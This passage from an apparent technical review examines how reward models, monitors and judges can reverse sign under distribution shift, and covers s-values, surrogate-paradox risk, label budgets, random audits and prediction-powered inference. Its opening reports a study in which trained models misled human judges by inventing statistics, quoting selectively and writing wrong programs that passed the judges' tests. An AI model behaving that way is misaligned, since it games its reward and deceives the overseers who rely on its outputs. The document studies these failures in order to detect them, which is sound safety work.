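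The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the judge's tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the full test set and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

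The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Those models did become more accurate, and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong.

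## How large a shift would reverse the sign, and how likely is one?

If a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly, a worst-case shift of about half a nat reduces its accuracy to chance. Ordinary optimisation can move a model's outputs further than that, though seldom in the worst direction. Researchers can't estimate the likelihood of a harmful shift from validation data. They need results from earlier training runs, and they have published enough of these to rule out a high risk but not a lower one.

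### The smallest shift that removes an association

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how close an association is to losing its sign. Let θ be the association and P₀ the reference distribution. Among all the distributions P on which θ is zero, they look for the one nearest to P₀ in KL divergence:

s = sup exp(−KL(P‖P₀)), over all P with θ(P) = 0

Here sup means the largest value. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift would bring the association to zero, and a value of 0 means no shift of the kind considered would do so. The size of the shift in nats is −ln *s*.

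If θ is the mean of some variable Z, a theorem by Donsker and Varadhan reduces the search over all distributions to a search over one number:

s = inf E[exp(λZ)], over all λ

where inf means the smallest value and the average is over the reference data. The nearest distribution with a mean of zero gives each case a weight proportional to exp(λZ) at the best λ. When the mean starts out positive, that λ is negative, so cases with low Z gain weight.

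Pairwise accuracy fits this form. Let Z be 1 if the signal orders a pair correctly and −1 if it doesn't. With accuracy *p*, the mean of Z is 2*p* − 1, which is zero at 50%. The quantity to minimise is

*p*e^λ + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ)

Its derivative is zero when e^(2λ) = (1 − *p*)/*p*, and substituting this back gives

s = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

| Pairwise accuracy | s-value | Shift that brings it to chance |
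|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.09 nats |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.51 nats |
| 99% | 0.20 | 1.61 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 2.76 nats |

If a signal orders 90% of pairs correctly, the smallest shift that can cancel it makes wrongly ordered pairs five times as common, raising them from 10% of pairs to 50%. Any further shift in the same direction reverses the signal. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99.9% removes 99% of the errors, but it makes the necessary shift only about five times as large, measured by KL divergence.

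Best-of-*n* sampling moves the distribution of answers by at most 0.64 nats for the best of 4 answers, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 3.17 for the best of 64. These are the same order of magnitude as the shifts in the table. Only the orders of magnitude are comparable, because the figures for best-of-*n* describe single answers and the s-value describes pairs. (If both answers in a pair came independently from the shifted distribution, the pair's divergence would be twice as large.)

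A real shift also usually lowers accuracy less than a worst-case shift of the same size in nats, because it consists mostly of changes that don't affect accuracy, while the worst case consists entirely of making wrong pairs more common. The small Llama reward model that Le and colleagues tested had 74.0% accuracy, so a worst-case shift of 0.13 nats would have brought it to chance, yet it still scored 53.0% on another dataset.

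Gupta and Rothenhäusler say that any threshold should depend on the shifts one expects, but from experience they suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. Any reward model with less than 90% pairwise accuracy has an s-value above 0.6. That includes nearly every reward model, so the threshold is of little help in choosing between them.

### Shifts in one variable

The general s-value allows every aspect of the data to change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define a directional version, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable E changes, and everything else keeps its relation to E. For a mean, the formula becomes

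s_E = inf E[exp(λ E[Z | E])], over all λ

so Z is replaced by its average within each group that E defines. If the signal is better than chance in every group, s_E is 0, and no change in the mix of groups can bring pairwise accuracy down to 50%.

For the 2024 Skywork reward model, the size of the shift needed to reduce accuracy to chance depends heavily on what can change. The model was right on 74.7% of pairs whose styles matched and 46.6% of pairs in which style favoured the wrong answer. Suppose the second kind makes up 10% of a reference set, so overall accuracy is 71.9%. If the distribution can change in any way, the smallest shift that reduces accuracy to chance is 0.11 nats. If only the mix of the two kinds can change, the second kind has to grow from 10% to 88% of all pairs, a shift of 1.67 nats. Dividing the pairs into finer groups would allow smaller shifts to have the same effect,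 since the model did much worse on some subjects, such as maths, than on others.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate both versions with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that Francis Anscombe built in 1973 to give identical regression results. Each has a slope of 0.5 with a p-value of 0.002.

| Dataset | General s-value | s-value for shifts in *x* only |
|---|---|---|
| 1: scattered around a straight line | 0.465 | 0 |
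| 2: a smooth curve that rises and then falls | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3: a straight line with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
| 4: one *x* value for all points but one | 0 | 0 |

In the first dataset, the straight line is about right everywhere, so it doesn't matter which values of *x* the new data contain. In the second, new data with mostly high values of *x* would come from the top of the curve, where it is flat. In the fourth, the lone point is higher than all the others, so the slope stays positive under any reweighting. The zero for the third dataset is harder to explain, because putting all the weight on the outlier and the point to its right would give a falling line.

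For a correlation pooled across prompts, the necessary shift can be tiny. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the sign changed when hard prompts rose from 2% to 9% of the total. That change costs only

0.09 ln(0.09/0.02) + 0.91 ln(0.91/0.98) ≈ 0.07 nats

so the directional s-value for difficulty is about 0.93. Traffic could easily change by this much in a week. The coloured digits are at the other extreme. Colour matched the label on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, which is a shift of about 1.4 nats.

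Directional s-values can also show what to measure before using a signal somewhere new. Gupta and Rothenhäusler imagine a job programme tested in New York whose effect is sensitive to participants' age. Someone planning the same programme in Boston can find the average age of job seekers there, reweight the New York data as little as possible to match it, and recompute the effect. A developer could do the same with the share of hard prompts, which is much easier to estimate than the correctness of answers. The method fails if the relation between score and correctness has changed within each kind of prompt.

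### What the s-value leaves out

The s-value covers only shifts that reweight the reference data. It doesn't account for inputs absent from that data, such as a new language, a new type of attack or the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet. Many of the reversals in earlier sections came from inputs like these.

A perfect validation score can make a reward model look more robust to distribution shift than it is. Suppose the model orders all 1,000 validation pairs correctly. No reweighting of those pairs can produce an error, so the estimated s-value is 0. But a model with a true accuracy of 99.7% would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time, and a worst-case shift of 2.2 nats would be enough to reverse its sign. Even the 2.2-nat figure accounts only for rare cases of the kinds the developer sampled.

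For the shifts that it does cover, the s-value should be compared with the size of real shifts. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, warn that worst-case analyses are often too conservative and that even a small shift can overturn almost any result if the shift is unrestricted. They recommend measuring the KL divergence between real datasets, as other researchers have done for national surveys, and comparing the s-value with that. A developer could measure how much the mix of prompts changes from month to month and judge whether 0.07 nats is large by comparison.

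A known limit on the shift also changes how to report uncertainty. For the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann add √(2δ) to the usual margin of error, where δ is the largest KL divergence expected. With δ = 0.07, the extra margin is 0.37 standard deviations, and collecting more reference data doesn't reduce it. They also describe an approach that treats shifts as random rather than adversarial and estimates average robustness from how several estimators behave on one dataset. That estimate is closer to a forecast than a worst-case bound is.

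### The probability that training does harm

Medical statisticians have tried to estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox directly. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) start from an earlier trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new trial that measured only the surrogate. They fit two curves to the earlier trial, one for treated patients and one for controls, that give the expected outcome at each value of the surrogate.

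If those curves also held in the new trial, the new patients' surrogate values would be enough to predict the treatment's effect. Hsiao and colleagues assume instead that the new curves may differ. They draw hundreds of random pairs of curves centred on the fitted ones, and compute the effect on the outcome that each pair implies. They then report three measures:

- The resilience probability is the share of draws in which the treatment does harm. Despite the name, a high value is bad.
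- The resilience bound is a low percentile of the effects, such as the 10th. A positive bound means that at least 90% of the draws show a benefit.
- The resilience set contains all the assumptions about how far the curves may stray for which the bound is not negative.

They applied these measures to two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in a patient's count of CD4 immune cells over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The earlier trial had 830 patients with both measurements, and the new one had 352 with cell counts only. The resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, so the paradox seemed unlikely.

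These figures depend on how far the curves may stray. Hsiao and colleagues had to choose this variance themselves, because one earlier trial can't show how much such curves vary between trials, and they set it to 1.25. In their model, the implied effects are normally distributed with a variance proportional to the variance of the curves. The two reported figures imply a mean effect of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Raising the variance of the curves to 5 would double the standard deviation, raise the resilience probability to about 14% and make the bound negative. This dependence makes the resilience set the most useful of the three measures, since it shows which assumptions the conclusion needs.

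For an oversight signal, the earlier trial would be a past training run in which people labelled answers from both the original and the trained model. The new trial would be a run for which the developer has only scores. The developer would also have to guess how much the relation between score and quality changes from run to run.

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate that variation from several earlier trials. In simulations with ten earlier trials and flexible curves, the estimates averaged 76% when the true risk was 77%, and 8% when it was 8%. But when the true risk was 8%, wrongly assuming that the curves were straight lines gave an average estimate of 84%.

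Their test on real data is less convincing. They used a schizophrenia study and treated each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial. The surrogate was a short symptom questionnaire and the outcome a longer one. They held out one psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and one whose patients didn't, and estimated resilience probabilities of 0.15 and 0.02. The order is right, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the data can't distinguish the two.

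*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a simpler method, which Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2015. It ignores individual patients' curves and uses only each trial's effect on the surrogate and effect on the outcome. The method models these two effects as following a joint normal distribution across trials. The chance that a new trial shows opposite effects is the share of that distribution in which one effect is positive and the other negative. The dangerous part of that share is where the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse.

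This risk depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation. Suppose that across training runs, the gains in score and in quality both have a standard deviation of 1, and consider a new run with an average gain in score:

| Correlation between gains | Average gain in quality | Chance that quality falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 3 | under 0.1% |

The strongly correlated signal is much riskier because its typical benefit is close to zero. To bring the risk down to 5%, the run would need a score gain 0.57 standard deviations above the average. Elliott and colleagues also proposed estimating this kind of safety threshold from data, but *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* found the estimates too unstable to use, in both a glaucoma trial with 14 centres and a hypertension trial with 62.

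### Trial-level surrogacy

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still be almost useless for judging which treatments work. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) call the ability to predict patients' outcomes individual-level surrogacy, and the ability to predict treatment effects trial-level surrogacy. To test trial-level surrogacy, researchers collect many randomised trials and ask how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate.

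Breast cancer provides an example of each result. Some patients who take drugs before surgery have no detectable tumour left by the time of the operation. They later have relapses and other events at 0.44 times the rate of the rest. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on the share of such patients explained only 3% of the variance in its effect on later events. By contrast, in eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive tumours, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variance in the effect on overall survival.

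Buyse and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to direct effects and confounding, which also cause the surrogate paradox, but they think the most important cause may be that doctors react to the surrogate. If patients whose tumours remain get more aggressive treatment afterwards, a drug that clears fewer tumours may lead to the same survival. Oversight signals have this problem too. If human reviewers correct everything a monitor flags, a model that triggers more flags may do no more harm than one that triggers fewer.

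Trial-level surrogacy can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between treatment effects on tumour progression and on survival was 0.98 in 10 early trials and 0.46 in 22 later ones. Buyse and colleagues suggest this is because patients in the later trials had more effective treatments available once their disease had progressed.

A developer could test an oversight signal in the same way by treating each training run as a trial. For each run, they would record how much training raised the average score and how much it changed quality on a labelled sample, then correlate the two changes across runs. This would catch cases that pairwise accuracy misses, where the signal ranks answers perfectly before and after training but their average quality falls. The runs have to differ in the ways future runs will. Ten checkpoints from one run share a reward model and training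 data, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate runs.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Published studies run a slightly different test. They train language models with different reward models and correlate each reward model's accuracy on a benchmark with the quality of the language model trained with it.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had nine reward models label the same set of responses and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels. They then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models without knowing which was which. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and 17 for reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*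 (2025) also compared 17 reward models, using a related algorithm, GRPO. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Study | Benchmark score | Use of the reward model | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy on human preferences | Labels for training | 0.77 |
| Frick and colleagues | RewardBench, an older benchmark | Labels for training | Negative |
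| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark | Reinforcement learning | r² below 0.1 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | The paper's own benchmark, CARE | Reinforcement learning | r² above 0.6 |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of verdicts | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Score that also checks the reasoning | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 |

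The high correlations for training were mostly reported by researchers introducing the benchmark or score themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports a higher correlation with results than other benchmarks have. These tests may be better, but researchers can also choose a measure because it fits their own runs. With nine runs, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures that Frick and colleagues compared.

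Some low correlations may also be misleading. In *R-Align*, verdict accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the negative correlation they found describes differences among models that scored well. It doesn't mean that models with bad scores would be better.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects responses better than it predicts how well it trains a language model. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results improved with benchmark scores only among the weaker reward models. The better ones, scoring from 49.8 to 68.5, produced language models of about the same quality, unless the reward model was built from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the language model in training, or was trained on different prompts. In those cases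 results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe behind a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful, although they affect training differently. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average did, and suggest that training exploits any weakness. But one of their reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward, put the correct program first in only 44% of pairs, and the language model trained with it still came third of nine in the human votes. A reward model can therefore score below chance on one kind of task without harming a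 target that depends mostly on other kinds.

These correlations compare reward models with each other and not with the untrained model, so they don't give the probability that training makes a model worse. Four of the nine models that Frick and colleagues trained were rated 2 to 6 points below the untrained model, but each rating was uncertain by about 10 points either way, so training may not have harmed them. Even if 17 independent runs all improved the target, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 runs with no failures.

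## How can a reversal be detected when the target is costly to label?

A developer can usually detect a strong reversal by labelling a few dozen cases from the new distribution. Without any labels, the developer has to assume the sign, because the inputs and scores look the same whether the signal is correct or reversed.

Suppose a reward model has scored 10,000 pairs of answers to a new kind of question, and nobody has checked the answers. Perhaps the higher-scoring answer is the better one in 70% of pairs. If we swap "better" and "worse" in every pair, it is the better one in only 30%. The questions, answers and scores are the same either way, and so are the labels on the reference distribution. Any calculation that uses only these data gives the same result in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which case is real.

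Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Knowing the whole reference distribution and the whole distribution of new inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label given each input. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for guarantees that must hold within each class.

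Background knowledge often rules out one of the two cases. For example, someone who knows the law would reject a swap that counts the wrong deposit deadline as correct. But that knowledge is itself a kind of label, and developers mostly use oversight signals where they have little such knowledge.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares new inputs with reference inputs and warns when they differ. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) built one for models that classify rows of tables, and tested it on data with permuted labels and unaltered inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the alarm's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling procedure had slightly changed the inputs, and the alarm detected that change.

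Detectors also raise alarms for harmless shifts. One shift in income data raised accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 standard detectors that Nguyen and colleagues compared flagged it almost every time. Their own method did not flag it but gave false alarms on several other harmless shifts. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the signal has reversed.

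### Estimating accuracy without labels

Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data have to assume something about the shift, and some common assumptions rule out a reversal. Label shift, for example, assumes that the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The scores in each class then keep the same distribution too, so the AUROC can't change.

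Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Reweighting the labelled reference cases to match the new inputs can then detect a reversal caused by a growing share of hard prompts, but not one caused by a flipped shortcut that changes this probability. Garg and colleagues show that two assumptions about the shift can give different error rates for the same classifier and unlabelled data, so that data can't show which assumption holds.

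Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. For a pair of answers, a reward model's confidence is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the higher-scoring one. This is never below 50%, so average confidence can't indicate an accuracy below chance. Garg and colleagues propose a better estimate. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. They then use the share of new cases below that threshold as the predicted error rate on the new data.

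They prove that this works in a simple model with two features, a shortcut and a content feature that predicts the label perfectly. The result holds even if the shortcut flips completely. The classifier in that model makes errors only when the features conflict, and a conflict also lowers its confidence. The estimate becomes too optimistic if the content feature is weaker in the new data.

Real classifiers can be confident when a shortcut misleads them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting accuracy without labels on 29 datasets, correlating each method's predictions with the true accuracy of many models. On small photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, nine of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7. On chest X-rays from the subgroup where a shortcut misleads models most, only one method did, and six had negative correlations,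 meaning they tended to rank worse models higher. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, for instance, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently misclassify blond men.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found the same kind of blind spot. Image classifiers lost 17.3 points of confidence on average when corruption lowered their accuracy, but only 9.9 points when unfamiliar subtypes of known classes lowered it by the same amount. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones and reports good detection on several real shifts. But if an error estimator has learned from reference data that answers with citations are usually right, it would probably miss a reversal caused by citations.

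### How far a few labels go

Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a reversal when the signal is only at chance, and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. If the true pairwise accuracy is *a*, the number of labelled pairs needed is about

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 1.282 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)))/(0.5 − *a*)]²

| True pairwise accuracy | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 50 |
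| 40% | 210 |
| 45% | 850 |
| 48% | 5,350 |

With 50 pairs, the developer would declare a reversal if the signal got 18 or fewer right. By symmetry, the same numbers of labels would show that a signal with an accuracy of 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% or 52% does better than chance.

The reversals that take the most labels to detect also do the least damage per choice. Compared with choosing at random, choosing by a score with 45% accuracy loses a quarter as much quality as choosing by one with 30% accuracy, if the answers differ equally in quality. But training can compound even a small loss, so the larger sample is justified when the signal is used for training.

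These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so it's best to take each from a different prompt. They also assume correct labels. If raters choose the wrong answer at random in 20% of pairs, a signal that is 30% accurate appears to be 38% accurate, and the number of pairs needed rises from 50 to about 145. These random mistakes weaken the association without changing its sign. Raters who share the signal's bias are a worse problem, because more labels from them won't help.

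### Rare targets and random audits

Rare targets require many more labels. A developer needs roughly 20 harmful cases and plenty of harmless ones to detect that a monitor's AUROC is 0.3, with the same error rates as before. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 20 by labelling at random takes about 20,000 labels.

Labeling only flagged requests can't show whether a monitor has reversed, however many are labeled, because the test also depends on the harm rate among unflagged requests. When 2% of flagged requests are harmful, the monitor works if fewer than 2% of unflagged requests are harmful and is reversed if more than 2% are. Adding requests that users complained about doesn't solve the problem, because selecting requests this way can make a working monitor look reversed (Berkson's paradox).

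In this example, the developer can check for a reversal by labeling a small random sample of unflagged requests. If none of 149 sampled requests is harmful, the developer can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that at least 2% of unflagged requests are harmful. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of this size will contain no harmful requests 86% of the time. The check needs far fewer than 20,000 labels because it tests the sign at a single threshold and the developer has already reviewed flagged requests. If only 0.1% of flagged requests were harmful, the same check would need about 3,000 labels.

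An audit should give every case a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. A developer might label half of the flagged requests and 1% of the unflagged ones, then count each labelled request twice if it was flagged and 100 times if it was not. The weighted sample represents all traffic, including the requests that the monitor did not flag.

### Combining labels with machine scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct a large number of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

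average prediction on unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) on labelled cases

For example, a language-model judge might agree with a reward model on 62% of 10,000 pairs. People then label 200 more randomly chosen pairs of the same kind. The judge agrees with the reward model on 61% of these, but people agree with the reward model on only 44%. The corrected estimate of the reward model's accuracy is 62% + (44% − 61%) = 45%. With the judge alone, the developer would have concluded that the reward model was above chance, perhaps because both models score long answers higher. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the developer would still need more labels to be sure of a reversal.

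The method makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are, but its basic form requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. Labels from the reference distribution would correct the judge's errors there, but could leave the errors that appear after the shift uncorrected. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions for AI evaluation also require that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next. A team that labels more of the kinds of cases that looked bad last week needs a version designed for that.

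Chen, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how many labels this method saves in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With many unlabelled cases and the best weight on the predictions, the fraction of labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between predictions and labels. If the judge picks the better answer in 85% of pairs, both when the reward model is right and when it is wrong, R² is about 0.49. The number of labels needed to detect a reward model accuracy of 45% then falls from 850 to about 440.

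The best weight has the same sign as the correlation, so a reversed predictor is as useful as an equally strong correct one. If predictions and labels have equal variance and a correlation of −0.7, the best weight is about −0.7, and the developer needs 49% fewer labels than without the predictions. The standard weight of 1 would require 3.4 times as many labels as without the predictions. Both estimates are unbiased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed weight, even when the predictions are biased.

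### Checking repeatedly

Developers who monitor a signal continuously can't repeat an ordinary 5% test after every new label, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a repeated test on data streams in which nothing had changed, and it gave a false alarm on 75% of them.

Li's alternative is a betting method. In a simple version that tests the sign of a reward model, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and, after each labelled pair, multiplies it by 1.4 if the reward model was wrong and by 0.6 if it was right. If the model's accuracy is at least 50%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the accuracy is 30%, the stake reaches 20 after about 40 pairs on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution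 Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of guarantee with prediction-powered inference, so that the developer can detect a rise in a deployed model's error rate from a few true labels and many synthetic ones.

The signal itself may also change, for example when a company updates the language model it uses as a judge. Li regularly has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so a growing gap between the judge and the human labels must come from the judge. This method correctly attributed an unannounced version change to the judge in all 60 runs. The fixed examples can't reveal a reversal caused by new inputs, so detecting one requires fresh labels.

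### Finding the cause

A pairwise accuracy of 35% on new data shows that a signal has reversed, but it doesn't show why. Before looking for a cause, the developer should repeat the measurement with a second prompt template, because a poor template can push a good reward model's accuracy below chance. The tests below can then distinguish between the possible mechanisms.

**Within-prompt and pooled associations.** The developer labels several answers to each prompt and computes the association between the signal and correctness both among answers to the same prompt and across all answers. If the association is positive within prompts but negative overall, the mix of prompts is responsible. If it is negative within prompts too, the mix can't be the whole explanation, and a flipped shortcut is more likely. Only prompts with both right and wrong answers contribute to the within-prompt association.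 If a model answers correctly 90% of the time on every prompt, two answers to the same prompt differ in correctness only 18% of the time, so collecting 50 useful pairs takes about 280 prompts and 560 labels.

A signal can work overall and still be reversed for one language or topic. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes an algorithm that splits data into a tree of subgroups. The paper's main example is a job training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more among both Black and non-Black people. The algorithm uses some splits to make participants and non-participants more comparable, and others to look for nested subgroups with opposite effects. In principle, a developer could apply it to an oversight signal by replacing participation with a high score and earnings with correctness.

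The algorithm can find only subgroups that the recorded variables describe, and it assumes that none of these variables is a collider. A wide search also needs many labels to guard against chance reversals. Testing 20 separate subgroups for an accuracy of 30%, with a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, takes about 100 labelled pairs per subgroup, or 2,000 in total. Searching half of the data and testing only the most suspicious subgroup in the other half takes fewer labels.

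Pooling results across topics can hide a failure in one of them. Li simulated a loss of quality in a single topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the loss with the same number of judgments.

**Rewriting responses.** *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model relies on an attribute such as length by having a language model rewrite each response to change only that attribute, then measuring how the score changes. Comparing average scores for long and short answers may not isolate the effect of length, because the answers may also differ in other ways.

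Rewriting usually changes other things too, such as spelling mistakes. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, and estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. These are the scores for one review:

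| Version | Begins with a vowel? | Typos? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole test, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simpler methods became increasingly biased.

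Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of everything else. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalised typos more heavily in long answers. On leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a simple comparison of averages did, so some of the reported bias towards long answers may come from the data used to measure it.

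The method needs no correctness labels, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. But it shows only what the score responds to. In the two-feature model, it would estimate how much weight the reward model puts on citations, but the developer would still need labels to find out whether answers with citations tend to be right or wrong in the new data. It also can't find a shortcut that nobody thought to test.

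An automatic search can find some reversals. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words that most influence a reward model's scores and has a language model paraphrase them, repeating this until the preference flips. Such a search shows that a harmful edit exists, but not how often similar text occurs in practice.

If a signal might be tracking either of two things, the developer can write test cases in which they conflict. For a reward model that might be either judging the law or counting citations, the developer can write right answers without citations and wrong answers with several. The developer already knows which answers are right, so labeling them takes little work. Suppose the model would get 90% of these cases right if it were judging the law and 10% if it were counting citations. A majority vote over five independent cases would then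 identify the correct interpretation more than 99% of the time.

This is the best test for perfect aliasing. When used on a probe, it should include both a frozen and a refitted version of the probe. The test covers only the interpretations that the developer has thought of, and it doesn't estimate how often they conflict in real use.

**Comparing several signals.** Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the idea that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, make clear what such a method has to assume. Suppose the target is equally often 1 and −1, each signal also gives 1 or −1, and their errors are independent given the target. If signals *i* and *j* have balanced accuracies π*ᵢ* and π*ⱼ* (the average of their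 accuracies on positive and negative cases), their covariance is

(2π*ᵢ* − 1)(2π*ⱼ* − 1)

Three signals with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30% have pairwise covariances of 0.24, −0.24 and −0.16. Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 70% give the same covariances. The covariances therefore show that the third signal tends to disagree with the other two, but not whether the third signal or the other two are worse than chance. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most of the signals are better than chance.

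That assumption can fail for reward models because they share training data and biases. On the hard pairs in *RM-Bench*, for instance, most of the leading reward models had the wrong sign. It is more informative to compare signals that fail for different reasons, such as a reward model, a set of unit tests and a probe. Disagreement between them is an easy way to find where labels are most needed, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

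### Matching the test to the mechanism

Tests of ranking can miss harm caused by optimisation, so the developer has to label answers from the original model and the trained model. Detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in average quality, with the same error rates as before, takes about 430 labelled answers from each model. It takes about 215 from each if both models answer the same prompts and the quality of their answers correlates at 0.5 across prompts.

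| Mechanism | Test that can reveal it | Evidence that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of prompts changes | Associations within prompts and across all prompts | Rewrites of individual responses |
| A filter selects the cases people see | Random audit of all traffic | Any number of labels on filtered cases |
| A shortcut's link to the target flips | Rewrites, plus labels showing the new link | Drift alarms, model confidence and signals with the same shortcut |
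| The signal reverses for one subgroup | Subgroup search, confirmed on separate data | Overall accuracy |
| Two possible targets had identical labels in the fitting data | Cases where the two targets disagree | More test data of the original kind |
| Optimisation makes the average output worse | Labels on outputs from before and after | Pairwise accuracy and AUROC |
| The signal itself changes | Rescoring a fixed set of labelled examples | Average scores on new traffic |

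## Which methods of building a signal guard against reversal?

Several methods raise accuracy on cases where a shortcut opposes the target, and a few have moved a signal from below chance to above it. Each needs information that ordinary training data lack, such as a measurement of the shortcut, data in which its link to the target varies, or a second source of quality judgments. If that information is wrong or incomplete, the correction can leave part of the reversal uncorrected or create a new one in the opposite direction.

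### Training pairs that separate quality from style

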